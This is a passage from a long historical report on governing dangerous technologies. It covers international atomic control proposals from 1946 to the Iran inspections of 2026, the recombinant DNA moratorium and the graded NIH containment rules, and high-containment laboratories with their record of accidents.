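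Policing atomic energy by inspection alone would take many inspectors. The consultants cite an estimate of 300 for a single diffusion plant, which enriched uranium by passing it as a gas through porous barriers. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, probably including students. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a job. They also thought that an agency which only policed would fall behind the science, because its inspectors could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know. Every visit would call the host country's honesty into question, and a country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have reason to start its own secret programme.

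### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than nations, own and run all dangerous work and license much of the rest. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small changes. These problems were getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making a weapon from that material.

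| Activity | Who would run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, less strictly, thorium | The Authority | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | The Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | It must learn of new dangers first |
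| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Nations and private bodies | Adds nothing to a weapon |
| Small research reactors | Nations, under licence | Contain and make too little material |
| Power reactors with denatured fuel | Nations, under licence and supervision | Turning one reactor's fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |

Denaturing means mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element, which makes it much less suitable for bombs. Ordinary chemical methods cannot remove the added isotope.

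The division would change what inspectors had to look for. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would break the rules, and inspectors would not have to determine whether its ore was for peaceful purposes, as they would if countries could mine it themselves. The consultants called such a violation a "red light". They accepted that a country might camouflage one part of a secret programme, but thought it would be impossible to hide the whole effort from mine to bomb.

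This reasoning relied on the properties of uranium, the only substance found in nature in significant amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can yield explosive material only with uranium's help. Rich uranium deposits occur only in special geological conditions, so the Authority would have a limited area to survey and could learn of most trouble through its ordinary work. For example, engineers who visited a licensed reactor to give advice would see what was happening there. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the host country to open the site. The consultants did not explain what would happen if the country refused.

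Licensed power reactors would burn material that only the Authority's plants could make, and those plants would generate roughly as much power as the reactors they supplied. About half of all atomic power would therefore belong to an international monopoly. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as knowledge grew, so they wanted the Authority to lead the world in research.

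### How much warning a seizure would give

The Authority would have plants in countries far stronger than any guard it could post. The consultants therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among the major powers, so that if one country seized those within its borders, its rivals could take over similar ones within theirs. In a chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to influence a war.

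In April 1946, twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, made the estimate look less secure when they clarified how far anyone could rely on denaturing. They said that building a plant to remove the added isotope and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). A country that already had such a plant would need only some months. A year's warning from denatured stocks therefore depended on reasonable assurance that no hidden plant existed, which was the kind of fact the control system was supposed to establish.

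### The stages of transition

The United States would have to hand over knowledge and facilities, and the consultants wanted it to do so gradually. The Authority would start with the world's uranium and thorium, then take over production plants, and deal with explosives last. The United States would disclose its knowledge in step with this, first giving negotiators enough theory to judge the proposals. The Authority would get most of the remaining science when it was founded, industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb only at the end. Acheson's committee thought the first disclosure might save as much as a year for a country that could otherwise build bombs within five years.

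The plans also included stage gates, at least in outline. For example, the Authority's charter might require it to certify that it controlled raw materials before it took on certain other tasks. The United States could keep making bombs during the early stages and would still be ahead if the arrangement collapsed along the way.

Barnard and colleagues insisted that control of raw materials come first, because nothing else would work without it. They left most of the remaining schedule to diplomats, because they thought the order of these steps would determine whether nations accepted the plan but not whether it worked. They were right about this distinction, but the plan failed to win acceptance.

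### Controls first or disarmament first

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as American delegate, presented a revised plan on 14 June 1946 at the first meeting of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous work but added punishment for violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto such punishment, but Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters because he thought the time between a violation and its consequences would be too short for debate. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country which seized a plant might build a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

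Baruch also made the order of the main steps explicit. Once a system of control was working and penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and pass on its full know-how.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His convention would ban the making and use of atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months of ratification. Within six months each country would pass laws to punish violations on its own territory. The proposal included no international inspection. According to the newspaper report *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL* (Papers Past), Gromyko told a committee in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the Security Council could impose sanctions, which would have left the veto in place.

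Both governments had military reasons for the order they wanted. The United States was cutting its conventional forces and relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet divisions in Europe. The Soviet Union relied on keeping the locations of its factories and military sites secret, because an attacker could not bomb them without knowing where they were. Under Baruch's plan, foreign geologists would search Soviet territory for uranium long before the Americans gave up their last bomb. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to disarm on the basis of other countries' promises. Each plan thus required the other side to give up its main protection first, and the Soviet loss would have been irreversible, because the locations could not be made secret again.

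The veto clause made matters worse. Goldschmidt counts only Poland on the Soviet side in the twelve-member commission, so the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on whether it had broken the rules. It is also unclear what the clause would have achieved, because punishing a great power would probably have meant war under any voting procedure.

In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to trace a change in the Soviet position. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. This did not satisfy Baruch, who pressed for a vote on his own principles. On 30 December the commission adopted them by ten votes to none, with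 the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, so the vote did not settle the matter. OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko offered a fuller scheme. Nations would keep their own facilities, but an International Control Commission would regularly inspect mines and plants in every country, check their accounts and stocks, and carry out special investigations when it suspected a violation. Gromyko still insisted that the ban on weapons take effect before the convention that would create the inspectors. The majority rejected the scheme by nine votes to two on 5 April 1948, and on 17 May the UN Atomic Energy Commission reported that it was deadlocked.

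The Soviet delegation complained that Baruch's plan "postponed everything essential", in the words of a 1949 parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. It also pointed out that the Americans had praised inspection as the best method of control, then lost interest once the Soviet Union offered it. The second complaint was somewhat unfair, because the consultants had rejected inspection as the sole safeguard before the talks began.

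Other governments pursued their own nuclear programs without waiting for the outcome. The Soviet Union started its first reactor less than a week before the December 1946 vote. In January 1947 Britain secretly decided to make its own bomb, after a new American law had ended the two countries' wartime collaboration. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

### Whether any version could have been accepted

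Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two powers mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement. Holloway is similarly doubtful about the Soviet side. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he had an interest in appearing reasonable whether or not he wanted an agreement. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

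Gromyko's recollection is weak evidence because he was a participant and gave it so long afterwards. The crash programme is stronger evidence, though a government that hoped for an agreement might also have started one in case the talks failed.

Goldschmidt helped to write the statement that rejected the Soviet proposals of 1947, and later wondered whether he had helped to waste a unique chance. The day after Gromyko presented the proposals, Goldschmidt told colleagues that the odds of an agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. In 1986 he still did not believe that either power would have renounced the bomb in 1948. But he thought that if the talks had been well advanced by the first Soviet test, they might have led to a treaty that left two countries with a few bombs each, before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb. He also allowed that the Soviet leaders may have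 offered inspection only because they knew the West would refuse.

The evidence from Moscow counts heavily against the possibility of full disarmament. It counts less against Goldschmidt's smaller bargain, which would have let Stalin keep a bomb, but nobody can say whether he would have accepted inspectors in return. Delay also made disarmament harder to verify, whatever anyone's motives. Goldschmidt argues that the United States could not have hidden a significant number of bombs while it had only a couple of dozen. By 1986 the superpowers had tens of thousands, and no inspector could have checked a claim to have destroyed them all.

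### Safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The system that governments built resembles the one they rejected in 1948. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and runs safeguards. Under these safeguards, countries declare their nuclear material and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five countries that tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep theirs but must negotiate towards disarmament.

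Goldschmidt observes that the arguments he and his colleagues used in 1948 would also have defeated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had called it "completely unrealistic" to expect a country to renounce the bomb without assurance that nobody else could make one. Yet by February 1986, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had joined the treaty. The Soviet scheme was stricter in one respect, since it covered uranium mines, which safeguards largely left out at the time because Western producers wanted to protect commercial secrets.

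The NPT avoided the quarrel over order by having countries without bombs accept controls first and those with bombs disarm at some unstated later time. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) notes that in the 1940s and 1950s people saw the spread of weapons to new countries and the growth of existing arsenals as one problem. The treaty has firm rules against the spread of weapons but relies on good faith to deal with existing arsenals.

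Nine countries have nuclear weapons in 2026, far fewer than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be as many as 25 in the 1970s. South Africa built a handful of bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty deserves some of the credit, but American security guarantees and the expense of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from trying, and these causes are hard to separate. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and it has done little to restrain them. Members may also leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

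The treaty is weakest on the problem the consultants identified, because it lets nations run enrichment plants, and the same machines can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Limits on enrichment come from export controls and separate agreements. In a 2015 agreement, for example, Iran promised not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67% uranium-235 for fifteen years. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. Reaching that level takes almost all the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90%.

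In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and IAEA inspectors lost access to nearly all of them. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began on 13 June. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stock's size, composition or location. According to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026), the agency's board demanded in June 2026 that Iran account for the material and let inspectors in, but the inspectors were still waiting in November.

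By then the two sides were arguing about which steps should come first. Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic report *غروسي* describes how Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, wanted inspectors to return step by step while political talks continued separately. Iran wanted a wider political settlement first. A deputy foreign minister said the agency would get no access until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, and suggested that the agency wanted to see the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. Justified or not, this suspicion resembles the Soviet fear in 1946 that inspectors would also help an attacker.

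### What depended on uranium

Scarce material and large plants made control partly feasible. Making an atomic bomb requires uranium at some stage, and the enrichment plants of 1946 were enormous and used vast amounts of electricity. The consultants warned that plants need not always be so large, and engineers later turned to centrifuges, which need far less power and fit into much smaller buildings. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, a day before inspectors were due to visit, but bombing prevented the visit. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a network of tunnels, but that its exact location remains unconfirmed. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the 1946 plans partly for lessons about AI, consider nuclear work easier to verify than AI development.

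Other parts of the 1946 design would suit a technology that needed no rare material. A rule against an act is easier to check than a rule against a purpose, although inspectors still have to be able to detect the act. An agency that does its own research is more likely to recognise a new danger than one that only enforces rules.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether inspection or disarmament should come first because the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union had secrets that protected it from the bomb, and neither would give up its advantage first. This disagreement did not depend on the properties of uranium.

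## Recombinant DNA and graded containment after 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In a typical experiment, a biologist uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA from a bacterium, and inserts a piece of DNA from another species, such as a frog. The biologist then puts the ring back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece each time it divides. The method gave researchers many copies of any gene they wanted to study, and by the early 1980s companies were using it to make human insulin in bacteria.

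Laboratories could do recombinant DNA work with common bacteria and enzymes that biologists shared, so there was no rare material to control, as there was with uranium for atomic energy. In 1974 some of the biologists who had developed the technique instead asked their colleagues to stop the most worrying experiments. They then helped write rules for resuming most of the work in graded containment, and later supported relaxing those rules.

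### The pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the combined DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard of the plan, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn.

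Such work soon became much easier. In 1972 biologists found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so any two pieces cut with it can join. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory had isolated the enzyme, described what it could do. The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. In April 1974 he and six other scientists met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

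Their letter, published in July 1974, asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give a strain of bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that it lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other viral DNA. The moratorium was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or developed ways to keep the molecules from spreading.

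Nobody could enforce the request, so it depended on the standing of the people who made it. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped his own work on new plasmids and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, wrote to *Nature* to complain that the statement was pompous.

### Asilomar

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg drew up the final list of about 150 scientists, around 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. They had to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms.

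The scientists did not know enough to estimate the hazards, and the experiments that could have provided the evidence were among those they feared. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted biological containment as a partial solution, because biologists could check that a weakened bacterium would die outside the laboratory even if they did not know how dangerous its inserted DNA was. One group worked late that night and by morning had designed a safer virus for carrying DNA into bacteria.

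On the last morning, an overwhelming majority voted that work should proceed with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the organisers' full statement. They included James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions, and Joshua Lederberg, who feared that the recommendations would become law.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, argued that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Because the first estimates would be partly guesswork, they recommended starting with high protection and adjusting it as knowledge improved. They considered some experiments too dangerous to do with the containment then available. They also called for research on how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and for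 answers to the main open questions before anyone used the technique on a large scale.

The day after the meeting ended, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, adopted the statement as interim rules. The committee then spent most of the year writing permanent ones.

### How the 1976 guidelines worked

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They assigned every permitted experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and most experiments also a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK refers to *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had used for decades and that does not usually settle in the human gut.

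| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for some procedures |
| P3 | Air pressure below that of the rest of the building, so that air flows inward |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airtight cabinets that workers reach into through gloves |
| EK1 | K-12 with plasmids or viruses that are unlikely to spread to other bacteria |
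| EK2 | A weakened version, with laboratory tests showing that no more than one in 100 million would keep the inserted DNA alive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

Physical and biological containment were each meant to hold if the other failed, as in Drexler's later plan. Biologists weakened K-12 by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature, much like Drexler's "vitamin". Time's *Doomsday* described the strictest physical containment, a sealed trailer with airlocks and showers behind barbed wire on the NIH grounds, where "worst case" experiments on animal tumour viruses were due to begin.

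*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) shows how the committee classified experiments. Suppose a biologist looked for a chicken gene by cutting up all of the bird's DNA and putting the mixed fragments into *E. coli*. The guidelines required P3 and EK2 for this "shotgun" experiment, because nobody knew what else was in the mixture. If the biologist first purified the desired fragment to 99% and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, either level could drop by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. A biologist who started with the mixture could instead pick out the bacteria carrying the gene and study them thoroughly. If they proved free of harmful genes, work on them could continue at P2 and EK1. The guidelines thus contained small stage gates, where evidence about a particular piece of DNA could lower the containment required.

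Primate DNA needed stricter containment because its genes might work in people and it might carry hidden viruses that infect them. A shotgun experiment required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do the work. Requirements were lower for DNA from embryonic tissue, which is less likely to contain viruses.

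Some experiments were forbidden at any containment level. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, deliberately clone genes for very powerful toxins, or make plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species. They also could not release recombinant organisms into the environment, or give microbes a new drug resistance that might make a medicine useless. They needed special permission to grow more than 10 litres of culture if the recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product.

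### From P3 to exempt

The first major revision took effect on 2 January 1979. It lowered containment for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), about 80% of studies used K-12, and NIH lowered the requirements for many of these in January 1980. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12. The chicken experiment, which had needed a P3 laboratory and weakened bacteria five years earlier, no longer came under the guidelines.

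Most of the argument for these changes concerned K-12 itself. In June 1977 experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review old and new information about the strain. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that they agreed it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. A bacterium has to survive, spread and do damage to cause an epidemic, and K-12 survived poorly even before anyone weakened it.

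Some of this evidence had been available at Asilomar, where Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Anderson also asked members of the panel on plasmids to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly conceded that they had too little experience. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued the guidelines, later regretted that those who wrote them had not consulted more experts on infection. The first rules were therefore stricter than they might have been, partly because too few of these experts were involved in writing them.

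NIH also tested the danger directly. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues chose polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice but apparently not people. Mice would therefore be a sensitive test of whether bacteria carrying its DNA could start an infection. The 1976 guidelines required P4 and EK2 for this kind of work, since no EK3 system existed.

The team needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was without bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reported that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, though a thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough on average to infect a mouse. Mice that ate microgram quantities of the DNA did not become infected. In the main experiments, mice that were fed or injected with bacteria carrying a single copy of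 the viral DNA did not become infected either.

The polyoma results made it look much less likely that gut bacteria would spread a tumour virus, which was one of the feared accidents. But they covered only one virus and one bacterial strain, so they could not show that every combination was safe. The team published them in 1979, after the first revision had taken effect, so the published results could support only the later relaxations. A lawsuit had tried to stop the study in May 1977, and a federal court did not rule in the government's favour until March 1978.

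Experience also provided evidence about the risk. By 1983, Talbot writes, laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. If a million independent experiments cause no harm, and people would have noticed any, the average risk per experiment is very probably below about three in a million. This estimate applies only to the kinds of experiment that laboratories had done, not to those the guidelines forbade.

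Some experiments prohibited in 1976 were later allowed with approval. According to Tennessee Tech's *TTU Guide to the NIH Guidelines*, experiments that create medically important drug resistance or involve genes for extremely potent toxins need permission from NIH and a local committee. NIH was still amending the guidelines in 2024.

### Why the first revision took so long

In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson admits that within six months the rules clearly needed revising. The revision took two and a half years, during which the rules were "practically frozen". The original guidelines called for annual reviews but had no procedure for making changes. The advisory committee proposed a new version in 1977, after the Falmouth workshop, and NIH then held a public hearing, consulted specialists on viruses and plant diseases, and assessed the environmental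 effects. It mailed a revised proposal to more than 2,500 people in July 1978 and received 170 replies. The health department, which oversees NIH, held another hearing before releasing the final text that December.

The revision made later changes much easier. Anyone could propose an amendment. NIH published it at least 30 days before an open meeting of the advisory committee, the committee voted, and a federal official made the decision. Over the next few years NIH amended the guidelines about every three months. The committee grew from 14 members, all scientists at first, to 25, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

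In 1981 David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a plan by Susan Gottesman that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. NIH adopted the plan in April 1982.

### Who had to comply

NIH (1976) applied the guidelines to its own laboratories and to the researchers it funded, and could enforce them by withholding money. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the research they funded. The guidelines were not law, so a company that used its own money could legally ignore them.

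In 1977, a committee of federal agencies recommended that Congress extend the rules to industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year, some with heavy penalties, and scientific organisations lobbied hard against them. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

Many companies complied anyway. In January 1980 NIH added a procedure that let them register their experiments while protecting their trade secrets, and by 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees. Some asked permission to exceed the 10-litre limit, and NIH approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and interferon. The companies may have wanted to avoid a federal law, or to protect themselves in court if something went wrong. Either motive could weaken once the public stopped worrying, and a company that wanted to hide its work did not have to register it.

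Some state and local governments made the NIH guidelines mandatory, which Congress had not done. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a review board studied the matter. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council adopted their report in February 1977. Several other towns, New York State and Maryland also made the guidelines mandatory.

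Local rules made up for some of the missing federal law, but only in places that adopted them, and a laboratory that disliked its town's rules could move. Fredrickson feared a "Balkanization" of the research, in which every town set its own standards.

Britain published guidelines in 1976. Singer found them similar overall to the American ones, although they banned no experiment outright. Their standards were somewhat stricter for the lower levels of physical containment and apparently less strict for the highest level. The Americans had written a detailed code, while the British set minimum rules and let a central advisory group develop them case by case. By 1990 Britain had given a government regulator legal authority over the work, and the European Community was drafting directives that would require its members to pass laws.

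These countries largely agreed without a treaty. Their scientists had met at Asilomar and read the same journals, and no government had to give up a military advantage to adopt the rules, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union would have had to in 1946. The researchers also expected the restrictions to loosen as knowledge improved, which made strict ones easier to accept at the start.

### Whether the staging worked

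On a favourable reading, scientists paused under uncertainty, started with strict rules, and relaxed them as evidence accumulated. Much of the record supports this, though Fredrickson, Singer and Talbot all worked at NIH and had reason to think well of its rules. The pause was short, and the work resumed under conditions people could check. Biological containment, which hardly existed in 1974, became a working technology within two years.

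The record is weaker evidence that graded containment would work against a real danger. The Asilomar statement predicted that later revisions would move experiments up or down the scale, but every major revision from 1978 to 1982 moved the general level down. Nobody found out whether NIH could have tightened the rules quickly after bad news, once thousands of laboratories were doing the work and companies were selling products. The lack of accidents also doesn't show that the containment was necessary, because K-12 would probably have been harmless without it.

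Critics such as Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright, who both wrote histories of the controversy, argue that the scientists framed the risk too narrowly, treating it as a matter of laboratory safety and leaving out weapons and the public's right to choose. The way Asilomar was organised supports part of this criticism. Berg invited people for their scientific expertise, and the few lawyers who came were there to advise. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking that the moratorium continue until the public had a say, but participants never formally discussed the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later noted the absence of ecologists.

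NIH did more to involve the public afterwards. Fredrickson held a public hearing before he issued the first guidelines, although the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, noted that people still complained of being left out. In Cambridge, ordinary citizens accepted nearly the same rules as the scientists, which suggests that wider participation would not have changed the containment levels much. The Cambridge result does not answer the critics' larger point, because the board considered whether local laboratories were safe, not what the technology should be used for.

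The critics have a stronger case on weapons. In June 1982 the NIH advisory committee voted against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. The committee reasoned that the international convention of 1972 already prohibited such weapons, however they were made. But the convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, was secretly running a large weapons programme. A ban in the guidelines would not have affected that programme, since NIH could penalise only the people it funded. But with a ban, NIH would have made clear to American biologists that their responsibility covered misuse as well as accidents.

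## High-containment laboratories and research that makes viruses more dangerous

The recombinant DNA rules of 1976 mostly applied to work with bacteria that turned out to be harmless. Laboratories that study Ebola, SARS or smallpox handle viruses that can kill people, so their record is a better test of physical containment. A few of them also do experiments that could make a virus more dangerous than its natural form, and the US government has changed its policy several times on which of these experiments to fund.

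### Four biosafety levels

Laboratories today work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL), which succeeded the P1 to P4 levels of 1976. Each level adds barriers to those required by the level below.

| Level | Typical organisms | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that do not make healthy adults ill | Open benches and ordinary hygiene |
| BSL-2 | Causes of mostly treatable disease, such as *Salmonella* | Limited access, and cabinets for work that creates splashes or droplets |
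| BSL-3 | Causes of serious disease that can spread through the air, such as tuberculosis | Cabinets for all open work, double doors, air that flows inward |
| BSL-4 | Causes of often fatal disease with little or no treatment, such as Nipah virus | Sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply, filtered exhaust, decontamination on leaving |

Dark Daily's *Of 27 BSL-4 labs assessed, Global Biolabs ranked only seven* notes that nearly all clinical laboratories that test for infections work at the two lower biosafety levels. Governments and universities run most of the others.

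The number of top-level laboratories is growing. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports 38 for 2010 and 2011, most of them in Europe and the United States. By 2023 there were 51 in 27 countries, according to Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds*. Including those under construction or planned, the total was 69, ten more than two years earlier, according to King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023). Most of the new construction is in Asia, and King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) reports that about three quarters of the operating laboratories are in cities.

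Level 3 laboratories are far more common. The United States alone had 1,362 in 2008, but CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* found that no full worldwide list exists. Without one, nobody can turn a count of accidents into a reliable failure rate.

### Counting infections and escapes

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues tried to count laboratory accidents in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023). They searched a database of medical papers and three collections of incident reports for accounts in English, Chinese or German. The 94 usable reports they found described 309 people infected through laboratory work, eight of whom died. They also listed 16 escapes, in which a pathogen got past the equipment meant to hold it. In 12 of these, the pathogen got outside the laboratory.

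Most of the infections came from ordinary microbes. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, caused half of them, including 109 in a single outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories in 38 American states. Only three infections involved organisms in the highest risk group, though few people work with those. Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections, and needlestick injuries and spills caused about 7% each.

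The escapes involved more dangerous organisms, and a few did great harm. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and bacteria that escaped from the plant infected 10,528 people with brucellosis, a disease that causes long-lasting fever. Brucellosis rarely passes from person to person, so the outbreak could not sustain itself, but a respiratory virus might have kept spreading.

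These totals are certainly too low. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections and China for 11, which probably reflects differences in reporting more than in safety. Nine online articles supplied more than half the cases. Blacksell and colleagues warn that their figures may be only "the tip of the iceberg", because no worldwide rule requires laboratories to report accidents and a worker who catches a common disease may have caught it elsewhere. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, extended the period to 2024 and found 712 cases. Three more years alone are unlikely to account for so large an increase.

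Compulsory reporting reveals many more incidents. American laboratories that handle certain listed pathogens must report any release, and they filed 639 reports between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of these involved an infection, and nobody died or infected anyone else. Many of the releases were minor, so the figure is not comparable with the 16 escapes, but it indicates how much a search of published accounts can miss.

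### How three viruses got out

The period Blacksell and colleagues covered leaves out some of the best-known accidents, including the 1979 release of anthrax from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk. It also leaves out the last death from smallpox. In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with the disease less than a year after the last natural case, in Somalia. Parker, who worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, died in September. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, killed himself.

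A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a service duct, but a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law, and the route is still disputed. The World Health Organization (WHO) had already told Bedson that his facilities fell short of its standards. The laboratory was due to close at the end of the year to reduce the danger. Bedson had stepped up the work to finish before then, which may have increased the danger for a few months.

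The SARS coronavirus, which killed nearly 800 people in 2003, escaped from laboratories in three places within a year of the epidemic's end. The first escape was in Singapore in August 2003, when a graduate student working on West Nile virus in a level 3 laboratory caught SARS because the samples were contaminated with SARS virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that investigators found poor records, faulty equipment and a student with too little training. Health officials traced 84 contacts, none of whom fell ill.

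In December a researcher in Taipei caught the virus in a level 4 laboratory. He had 74 contacts and infected none of them. In Beijing the following spring, workers at the national virology institute handled virus they wrongly believed had been killed. Blacksell and colleagues list 11 cases and 747 people exposed. The mother of one infected student died. The review's total of eight deaths excludes hers because it covers only people who worked or studied in laboratories.

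Contact tracing and quarantine contained all three SARS escapes. This was easier than it would be with influenza, because people with SARS are most infectious after they become visibly ill. The level 4 case shows that even the strictest containment can fail when a worker makes a mistake.

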